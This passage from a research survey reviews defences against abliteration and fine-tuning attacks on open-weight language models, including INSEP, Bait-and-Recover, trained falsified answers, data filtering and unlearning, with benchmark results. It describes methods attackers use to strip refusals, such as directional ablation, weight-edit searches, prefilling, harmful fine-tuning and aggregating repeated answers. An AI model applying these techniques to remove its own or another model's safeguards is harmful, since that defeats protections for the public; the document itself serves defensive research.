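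Training has to stop the bait and the recovery from cancelling out, because the easiest way to restore the original activations is to have no bait. Gao and colleagues therefore update only the recovery when training the model to restore activations, and only the bait when training it to corrupt them. They train baits in a band of layers from the middle of the model towards its end, first in the odd-numbered layers and then in the even-numbered ones.

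To test the defence, they ran an automated search of 200 weight edits and recorded the lowest refusal rate it reached without exceeding a limit on KL divergence. The limit is 0.1 in the first two columns of figures and 1.0 in the last.

| Model | Undefended | Defended | Defended, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 46% | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 60% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 67% | 64% |
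| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 82% | 59% |
| Average | 16.25% | 71.75% | 54% |

The defence had almost no effect on scores in a test of knowledge, though Gemma 3 1B lost 3.9 points on instruction following. All the attacks estimated the refusal direction by a difference in means, which is what the bait is trained to corrupt. Gao and colleagues did not test other estimators. They also do not claim that the defence protects against harmful fine-tuning, which doesn't require an estimate of the direction.

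### INSEP and separability

The difference between two averages shows how far apart the groups are, but not how easily one can tell them apart. That also depends on the spread within each group. Brugere and colleagues base their defence, INSEP, on a measure that includes both. At each layer they measure every prompt's position along the refusal direction, and define separability as

$$d = \frac{(\mu_U - \mu_S)^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_S^2},$$

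where $\mu_U$ and $\sigma_U^2$ are the mean and variance of the positions for harmful prompts, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are those for harmless ones.

In the earlier example, the harmful mean was at position 6.4 and the harmless mean at 1.4, a gap of 5. If both variances are 1, separability is 5²/2 = 12.5. If training narrows the gap to 1 without changing the variances, separability falls to 1²/2 = 0.5. For bell-shaped distributions, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 0.6% of prompts in the first case and 31% in the second. The attacker can still calculate a difference in means, but the two groups now overlap heavily along that direction, so removing it should have little effect on refusal.

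A model can lower its separability only by making the two groups of positions overlap more. Shrinking the activations alone doesn't change it. Halving every position reduces the gap from 5 to 2.5 and both variances from 1 to 0.25, which leaves the separability at 6.25/0.5 = 12.5.

The attacker chooses which prompts to use to estimate the refusal direction, and harmful and harmless prompts separate much more clearly in some sets than in others. INSEP therefore trains on the most difficult prompts it can find. At each step it draws a batch of harmful and harmless prompts and rescales their activations so that the spread is equal in all directions. It then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average, and keeps the prompts from each group that separate most clearly along it. INSEP restricts the choice of axis in this way because activations have thousands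 of dimensions, and with fewer prompts than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly.

INSEP next calculates the difference in means for the selected prompts and trains a small addition to the weights to reduce their separability along it. Later steps repeat the selection with new prompts, since training may have made others the easiest to separate. The full loss is

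$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d \frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}.$$

The first term is the separability of the model being trained, $\theta$, relative to the original's, $\theta_0$, averaged over a chosen number of the most separable layers. The weights $\lambda$ set each term's importance. $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss on the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the loss on its answers to harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues leave out cases where the original model wrongly complied or refused, so that training doesn't reinforce those mistakes. $\mathcal{P}$ trains the model to refuse even after an opening that sounds compliant, which protects against prefilling.

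### Why erasing the concept would not work

Brugere and colleagues compare INSEP with two existing methods of linear concept erasure, which removes a concept from a model's activations. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. LEACE makes it provably impossible for any linear classifier to detect the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible.

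Applying either method to refusal would disable it, which is the attacker's goal. Later layers use the difference between harmful and harmless prompts to decide whether to refuse, so erasing that difference without retraining those layers would leave them no basis for refusing. INSEP removes the same kind of difference gradually, while $\mathcal{R}$ penalises any loss of refusals. The model can satisfy both only by basing its refusals on something that ablating the difference in means does not remove.

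The signal that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones could be non-linear. Suppose half the harmful prompts have position −2 along some direction, the other half have position 2, and all the harmless ones have position 0. Both means are 0, so separability is 0, and no single threshold separates the groups. But squaring the positions gives 4 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, and an MLP can compute something close to a square. A model could refuse this way without giving the attacker a difference in means to remove. INSEP also measures activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the signal might remain at other tokens, or at layers INSEP doesn't constrain.

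Brugere and colleagues don't identify which mechanism produces refusal in their defended models. INSEP ranked first on average in their own comparison of seven defences, and it still worked when the attacker's prompts came from a different collection than the training prompts. INSEP therefore does more than hide an unchanged mechanism. But the researchers did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction by gradient descent on the defended model, as Wollschläger's group did on ordinary models. It is therefore unclear whether the new mechanism is hard to remove or only hard to find with averages. Reducing separability could also make harmful requests harder for the developer's monitoring to detect.

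### Letting refusal go and falsifying the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure instead assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers to hazardous requests once that has happened. The unedited model should still refuse those requests and answer harmless ones normally.

This works only if the ablation itself triggers the false answers. Russinovich first showed that this is possible using a harmless string of text as a marker. He trained one version of Qwen3 14B to produce the marker during a simulated ablation, and a second version to produce it without one. The first version produced the marker in 0.55% of responses before a real ablation and 99.98% after it. The second produced it in 78.31% before and 0.14% after. A model can therefore learn behaviour that almost never appears until someone removes its refusals.

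For the defence itself, he replaced the marker with answers that looked normal except for one false critical element. He first trained the model to produce such answers under simulated ablation, then sampled new answers from the ablated model and trained it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones. Throughout, separate terms kept the unedited model's refusals and its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original's.

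Seven of the eight models tested met the criteria Russinovich had set in advance. After a new attack on each of them, a judge model found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90% of answers to hazardous requests that had not appeared in training. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence. The comparison matters because ablated models also make mistakes without the defence. For example, 73% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were fatally flawed with the defence, but 45% were without it, so the defence added only 28 points.

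Giving wrong answers is a weak defence if the attacker can spot them, and asking the same question repeatedly can reveal which details are consistent. An attacker who combined the most common details from 64 answers per request got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3 14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5 27B, in tests of 24 requests each. The defence worked better when the model repeated the same false detail. In a larger test on Qwen3 14B, ten of the 15 combined answers that the attacker would have trusted contained a critical error.

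Training the model to comply more readily did not restore correct answers either. Russinovich removed Qwen3 14B's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance but not accuracy. Afterward, 53 to 63% of its answers to new hazardous requests still had fatal flaws, compared with about 7 to 8% for the undefended model. The falsified answers earned the reward because they were detailed and relevant.

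A procedure with a fatal flaw would fail as written, but its false instructions could still create a new danger for the person following them or for others nearby. Russinovich acknowledges that safe deployment would need closer supervision of what the false answers contain. People who remove refusals for legitimate research could also receive these false answers.

### What the attacker must not know

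None of these defences depends entirely on keeping its existence secret, but they do require the attacker to lack more specific knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows about the decoys. In *Fool's Gold*, knowing about the defence may even deter the attacker, because nothing marks the false answers as false.

| Defence | What the attacker must lack | Attacks outside its scope or tests |
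|---|---|---|
| Refusal aliases | The original weights | All but one kind of ablation |
| Decoy directions | The original weights | Fine-tuning |
| Bait-and-Recover | A better estimator than a difference in means | Fine-tuning |
| INSEP | Prompts unlike those used in training | Fine-tuning; directions optimised on the defended model |
| Falsified answers | The original weights and an independent source of correct information | Fine-tuning on verified correct answers |

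In practice, Bait-and-Recover and INSEP also require the original weights to stay private, since an attacker who has them can edit the undefended model instead. The experiments used already public models as stand-ins for new releases.

The decoys require the original model to stay private, so a hosting platform could use them only for models that nobody has published yet. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that platforms could add the decoys before distributing a model, since the edit takes only minutes, but the originals of most models on a site like Hugging Face are already available.

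## Do the defences hold when they are tested side by side?

Most defences against abliteration did well in their developers' own experiments, but those experiments used different models, prompts and attacks. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier work and found that no defence had been tested against more than one attack of this kind or compared with more than four other defences. They therefore tested seven defences, including their own INSEP, against the same five attacks on eight models.

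### The INSEP benchmark

Of the other defences, ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases (AMRA) also target abliteration. Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training are more general, and Booster is meant to weaken the effect of harmful fine-tuning. The comparison does not include DeepRefusal or extended refusals. It also leaves out decoy directions and Bait-and-Recover, which appeared too late to be included.

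Four of the five attacks edit the weights: ordinary directional ablation, its affine version, an edit that removes several directions, and an automated search for a good edit. The fifth is prefilling. The models come from six families and have 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Brugere and colleagues trained each defence on every model three times, using a different random seed each time. For three of the weight edits, they also drew the attacker's prompts three times, giving nine measurements per attack. The other two attacks have three measurements each, so every defence has 33 per model. For each measurement, a classifier scored the harm in the model's answers from 0 to 1.

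Because a broken model also scores low on harm, the benchmark ranks defences by a composite score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence}, \text{directness}, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right).$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The formula uses the worst of the three behavioural measures, so a model that writes gibberish can't make up for it by rarely refusing. The last factor is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps.

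On Gemma 2 2B, AMRA had an average harm score of 0.007, the lowest of any defence on that model. But only 17% of the defended model's answers addressed the question, and its MMLU score fell from 58.2% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its composite score is therefore 0.993 × 0.170 × (0.285/0.582) ≈ 0.083, compared with 0.660 for the undefended model.

The table gives averages over the eight models (seven for AMRA, which the researchers could not apply to Phi-4). The last column uses only the most harmful of the five attacks on each model, the one an attacker would choose.

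| Defence | Mean harm | Mean composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defence | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases (AMRA) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

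AMRA has the second-lowest harm and the lowest mean composite score. Two other defences also made a model unusable. Latent adversarial training made Llama 3.2 1B refuse about 87% of harmless requests, and only 10% of Mistral 7B's answers were coherent after Booster was applied.

INSEP had the highest mean composite on all eight models and the highest worst-case composite on seven. On Mistral 7B, rerouting had a higher worst-case composite than INSEP (0.581 versus 0.559), but 38% of the rerouted model's answers were incoherent. INSEP raised over-refusal on Phi-4 from about 10% to 22%.

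Latent adversarial training can do much worse against a single attack than its average score suggests. On Qwen3 14B, its harm score was 0.01 or lower under three attacks but 0.81 under ordinary ablation. Across all models, its composite score was 58% lower in the worst case than on average, while INSEP's was 7% lower.

### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues built both the benchmark and the defence that won on it, and some of their choices put the other defences at a disadvantage. ReFAT, ART and AMRA had no public code, so they rebuilt them from the published descriptions. The rebuilt ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models. On Qwen2.5 7B it raised the harm score under prefilling from 0.10 to 0.53, even though the method trains a model to refuse. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, ReFAT had made ablation much less effective. The method may be less general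 than those tests suggested, but the rebuilt version may also differ from the original in some way that matters.

ART was probably undertrained on six of the eight models. Its published learning rate is meant for training all of a model's weights, but Brugere and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. They acknowledge that the published rate is too low for this, and they chose a higher one for two models but kept the published rate for the other six.

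Better settings helped most of the defences. Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 versions each of INSEP and four rivals on Qwen2.5 7B. Rerouting's best composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763, AMRA's from 0.416 to 0.743 and ART's from 0.607 to 0.730. INSEP's best version reached 0.949, still the highest, but by a much smaller margin than with default settings. Each of these best scores comes from a single training run picked for its high score. The search also did not take harm under ordinary ablation into account, and the best version of rerouting had a harm score of 0.82 under that attack.

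Four of the five attacks were weak even against the undefended Gemma 2 2B, with harm scores below 0.2, so a defence had little to protect against. This raises the average for "no defence" and makes the worst-case column more informative than the average.

INSEP had two further advantages in the benchmark. First, it is the only defence with a training term designed for prefilling. This made little difference, since INSEP still averaged 0.789 with prefilling left out of the score, against 0.540 for ART in second place. Second, the attacks measured the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, where INSEP also trains. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens of the prompt on Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP's worst-case harm was 0.33, compared with 0.15 in the main benchmark. Training on all five tokens reduced it to 0.13.

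### Fine-tuning defences against a weight edit

Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning usually assume that an attacker has to train the model further to get harmful answers from it. Kuo and colleagues tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with five such defences, including TAR and SEAM. A simple edit to the weights of one layer, with no fine-tuning, succeeded on 79 to 98% of harmful prompts on the defended models and 99% on the undefended model. TAR was the most effective defence against fine-tuning, cutting the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6% to 50.4%, but the weight edit still worked on 83% of prompts.

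The rates are high partly because Kuo and colleagues allowed up to 96 edits per prompt, but an attacker needs far fewer. In a related experiment, ten edits chosen using separate prompts achieved 85% of the full search's success on average.

TAR's apparent resistance depends heavily on the test. In another experiment in the paper, which used a different classifier to judge the answers, the weight edit succeeded on only 26% of prompts from the same benchmark, compared with 85% for the undefended model. On HarmBench, the paper gives TAR's figure as 33% in one place and 77% in another, with no explanation for the difference. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

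Kuo and colleagues tentatively suggest, from plots of three versions of a model, that TAR resists the edit better than SEAM because it keeps the activations for harmful and harmless prompts further apart. INSEP could be compatible with this explanation, even though it trains the model to bring the two groups closer together, because it does so only along the direction that abliteration estimates. In Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues found that this direction no longer separated the groups (an AUC of 0.488, about chance), while the best linear classifier still separated them almost perfectly (0.999).

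### The same defences against fine-tuning

Brugere and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The table compares the resulting harm scores with those from the most harmful weight edit, averaged over three seeds.

| Defence | After harmful fine-tuning | After worst weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
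| Representation rerouting | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| Refusal aliases (AMRA) | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.004 |
| No defence | 0.727 | 0.832 |

(Latent adversarial training scores 0.004 in the last column because that model refused everything, including harmless requests.)

After fine-tuning, every defence was within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven were worse than it, including Booster, which was designed to resist fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it didn't distinguish between the defences. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a ranking, but the fine-tuning result may be the most important one in the paper for a developer deciding whether to publish a model. INSEP cut the harm from the worst weight edit by more than four fifths, but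 an attacker who switched to a short training run restored nearly all of it.

A result from one model with a billion parameters is weak evidence for a general rule, but an independent test supports the same conclusion. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe the testing tool that Rambhatla's group at the University of Waterloo helped to build. They ran nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and discarded any result in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10%.

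Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, among them ReFAT, rerouting, latent adversarial training and TAR. Every model, defended or not, had a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Faulty reconstruction of the defences can't explain this, because Hossain and colleagues used the weights that each method's developers had released. An attacker who can choose and tune the method can get past all five defences, but the result doesn't show that ReFAT fails against abliteration, the attack it was built to resist.

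### Attacks on more than one direction

Other attacks still edit the weights but use more than a single difference in means. Some remove several directions together. Others compare the whole distribution of activations, including its spread, between harmful and harmless prompts. Brugere and colleagues cite a study in which removing several directions broke rerouting, which had withstood the removal of one. They cite another in which matching whole distributions removed refusals that the usual edit had left recoverable.

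Their own benchmark did not reproduce the first result. Rerouting had an average harm score of 0.24 when the attack removed several directions and 0.28 when it removed one. INSEP also held up reasonably well, at 0.11, although removing several directions was the most harmful attack against it on four of the eight models. The benchmark did not include an attack that matches whole distributions.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that ReFAT and DeepRefusal both protect a model against losing one refusal direction, when it ought to have several that can each produce a refusal alone. Their training finds a refusal direction by gradient descent, ablates it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction that the model now relies on, ablates both, and trains again. After $k$ rounds, the model has to refuse with all $k$ directions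 missing:

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. With one direction, this is ordinary ablation.

The method cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak to 1.6% across five models. Those jailbreaks work through the prompt, so the tests don't show whether the defence holds against an attacker who has the weights and can keep looking for directions, as was done in training. Against that attacker, the defence would depend on whether they run out of directions, or damage the model too badly, before it stops refusing.

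### What a sound test needs

Defences should be tested against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues for judging a defence by how it performs against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. It finds that developers of defences for language models mostly don't test against such attackers, even though researchers in adversarial machine learning learned to do so years ago.

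Brugere and colleagues attacked INSEP along the direction that still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The attack failed, with a harm score of 0.036 compared with 0.395 on the undefended model, so INSEP withstands at least one attack aimed at the information it leaves behind. But an attack that optimises a direction on the defended model remains untested, and they acknowledge that INSEP makes attacks harder without ruling them out.

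*A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that an adaptive attacker can also choose how long to train the model after release. It repeats an older argument that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper's group found that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred.

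A test also needs several kinds of attack, because a defence can be nearly immune to one and useless against another. It should combine them too, which the INSEP benchmark did not do. On a 3B Llama model defended with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues' weight edit succeeded on 41% of prompts, prefilling on 20%, and the two together on 80%.

Training and attacks both involve chance, so a single run of either isn't enough. On Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA's composite score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.416 over three training seeds with a standard error of 0.197. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 (0.197 × √3), so a single run could have made AMRA look very effective or almost useless. *A Few Steps Further* reports that new seeds, or changes to details such as the prompt template, overturned the original conclusions about TAR and about RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning.

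Response quality matters when evaluating both attacks and defences. Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability a model could lose under attack, because attacks without that limit produced some models that scored as harmful but had lost much of their competence. Evaluators also need to check the judge that scores the responses. Young cites a comparison in which agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judge models trained for the task.

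Brugere and colleagues compared a keyword count with their own judge on 500 harmful prompts and read the responses on which the two disagreed. For the INSEP version of Llama 3.2 1B, the judge labelled 37 harmful answers as refusals, typically because they came with a warning. The harm scores come from a separate classifier. For the ART version, the keyword count missed 163 evasive replies such as "I'm not sure what you're asking". None of the 163 led to a harmful answer when the researchers pressed the model to continue, so in practice they worked as refusals. But the model also evaded harmless questions in the same way, which a harm score alone would not have shown.

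No other group appears to have repeated the INSEP benchmark. Its largest models have 14 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues extended their attacks to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but the five defended models in their main comparison all have 8 billion.

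## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model protect better than refusal?

In the INSEP comparison, a short run of harmful fine-tuning undid all seven defences on the one model tested. Those defences are meant to control what a model does with its knowledge, so an attacker who gets past them can still use that knowledge. A developer could instead try to train a model without it.

A model that refuses to answer and one that doesn't know the answer can look alike to an ordinary user, but directional ablation helps an attacker only with the first. Subtracting a direction from the activations stops a model from refusing, which exposes whatever it knows, but can't supply facts that the weights don't contain. The attacker has to teach the model those facts or provide them in the prompt.

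### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in how much text about hazardous biology the researchers had removed from the training data.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checks the rest, so that harmless pages that mention pathogens can stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which is 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining.

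O'Brien and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Its questions are harmless but stand in for more dangerous information. A model can score 46% just by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version, and their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

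The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of text on hazardous biology. The training took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid one of those defences, representation rerouting, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

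These models had no chat training, so they had no trained refusals to ablate. The closest test to ablation was an attack that disturbed their activations. It raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the other version, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect it made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That is fair for a single abstract, but a model that can search and combine many papers might still save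 an attacker a lot of work.

### How long does the ignorance last?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker who can already fine-tune a model. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

Newer experiments use medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models have too little hazardous ability to measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a page could lose a passage about a drug and keep the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained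 with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models generalised better from refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered model did. Developers may therefore be able to combine filtering with refusal training.

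Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further by using some of the removed documents to train against medical knowledge. Ordinary training moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss. Every 50 steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way on medical text. In its simplest form, that step is

$$\theta' = \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

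where $\ell_{\text{medical}}$ is the loss on medical text, $\eta$ the current learning rate and $c$ the strength of the suppression.

The table shows their results for models with about one billion parameters. The loss columns give the increase in loss on test questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means less knowledge. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed for the model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered one.

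| Method | Medical loss | Biology loss | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

The model that appeared to have the least medical knowledge before the attack was one of the quickest to catch up with the others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that lower benchmark scores are only a proxy for whether an ability has been removed.

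Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 100,000 tokens, roughly one book, isn't directly comparable with the 305 million that O'Brien's models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the training tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and some of that improvement may come from learning the papers' vocabulary and style. On medical test questions, suppression still outperformed document filtering at the end of the longest attack, but by then token filtering did as well as suppression. The 20-fold gain in the last column therefore probably overstates how much more training it takes to recover the facts themselves.

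Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering slows an attacker at all. Different sets of weights can compute the same function but respond to fine-tuning at different speeds. They converted O'Brien's strictly filtered model into an equivalent set of weights without any data or training. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, it reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 58.5% in its original form and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering.

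That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A model can partly memorise the questions it trains on, and on new questions the filtered model scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one. With three runs each, that gap could be chance, but the result doesn't show that the models are equal either. The attack was also much shorter than O'Brien's. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a filtered model will always withstand a given number of fine-tuning steps. The result matters less for abliteration, because the converted model gives the same answers as before and so gains no dangerous knowledge until someone trains it.

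### Safety data in pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a precise fact out of a model because the fact comes from a small number of documents. But a willingness to be rude or to help with a crime doesn't depend on particular documents, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Some developers therefore keep toxic or otherwise unpleasant text but change how the model encounters it during pretraining.

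Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether changing the pretraining data helps against ablation. They used published versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose pretraining combined up to four measures: removing unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, tagging harmful passages and adding conversations in which a model refuses. The version with all four lost the fewest refusals after ablation. The version with only removal and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other version before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterward.

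Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining the ingredients spreads safety across more of the model's internal features. But they did not measure that spread, and their test was small, with 50 harmful prompts and one simple edit.

The way the paper chose the direction to remove is also a problem. According to the paper, it subtracted each group's own mean from its activations and then looked for the direction of greatest variation. In the earlier example, this moves both the harmful mean (4, 5) and the harmless mean (1, 1) to (0, 0), which erases the difference that abliteration normally targets. The edit still reduced refusals in Llama 3.3 and GLM-4. It had no effect on Qwen3, although other researchers have removed most refusals from Qwen3 8B. The attack that the full recipe withstood may therefore have targeted the wrong direction.

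Fine-tuning is a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same safety-pretraining project and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Pretraining a model again is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. The best-known method, RMU, trains the model to produce activations close to a random vector on hazardous text while keeping its activations on other text unchanged. Glarou and Jaggi used RMU for the unlearning row in the table above.

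Rosati and colleagues give an example of how training can hide information without deleting it. Take a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0 and moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each training label. It first sees a harmful example labelled either 1 or −1, and then $k$ harmless examples labelled 0. The parameter ends at

$$\theta = \pm\,\eta(1-\eta)^k.$$

With $\eta$ = 0.5 and $k$ = 3, the output is 0.0625 or −0.0625. This is close to zero, as if the model had forgotten the harmful example, but the sign still matches the label. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows why a model's behaviour doesn't reliably show what its weights contain.

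Tamper-resistant training tries to make the removal last. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues applied their method, TAR, to both hazardous knowledge and refusals, and called it the first to withstand their red-teaming. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of computation, and because two outside evaluations had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods have the same limit of several hundred steps that outside tests found for other defences. Resisting fine-tuning is also not enough while the harmful knowledge remains in the model. Kuo and colleagues ran simple attacks without fine-tuning on defended models, and success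 rates across three benchmarks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer who can't prevent tampering can still measure what an attacker could achieve by it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing to test gpt-oss. It first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and preserved the model's abilities. It then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

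The results illustrate the difference between a model that refuses to answer and one that can't. The released model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On the cybersecurity tests, the original model had never refused, and further training barely helped. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

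The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about level with it in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that publishing the weights would add little risk. But a series of releases could each add little risk and together reach a dangerous level, as OpenAI acknowledges. These results also date from August 2025, and an attacker can retrain the same weights years later with better data and methods.

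Thinking Machines published the most recent comparable account from a developer, which covers its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) considers how prepared defenders are as well as how safe the model is, and recommends releasing models in stages because publication can't be undone.

Outsiders can run similar tests after release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes testing several open-weight models comparable in ability to the leading hosted ones, and says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole path.

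*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes, such as merging or compressing models. Even a thorough test can only give a lower bound on how much a model could help an attacker, because someone else may find a better method.

### What a filter cannot separate

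A filter strict enough to work also removes useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that O'Brien's hazardous-biology classifier catches 98% of its targets, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. A mild filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

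Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the harm from labelling mistakes by reserving part of the network for hazardous knowledge. Text labelled as hazardous can change only the reserved weights, and hazardous text that the filter misses also tends to affect mainly those weights. The developer sets them to zero after training. In a model with 254 million parameters, relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with strict filtering. After RMU, it took 13 million. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

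Neither approach works well for abilities that have both harmful and harmless uses. A model needs much the same skills to find a flaw in a program whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so a developer can't leave out the harmful use without weakening the harmless one. When gpt-oss failed OpenAI's hacking tests, the usual causes were poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early. A developer who fixes those faults to improve the model's coding help will also make it better at hacking.

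## Does an easily located safety mechanism make a model easier to strip?

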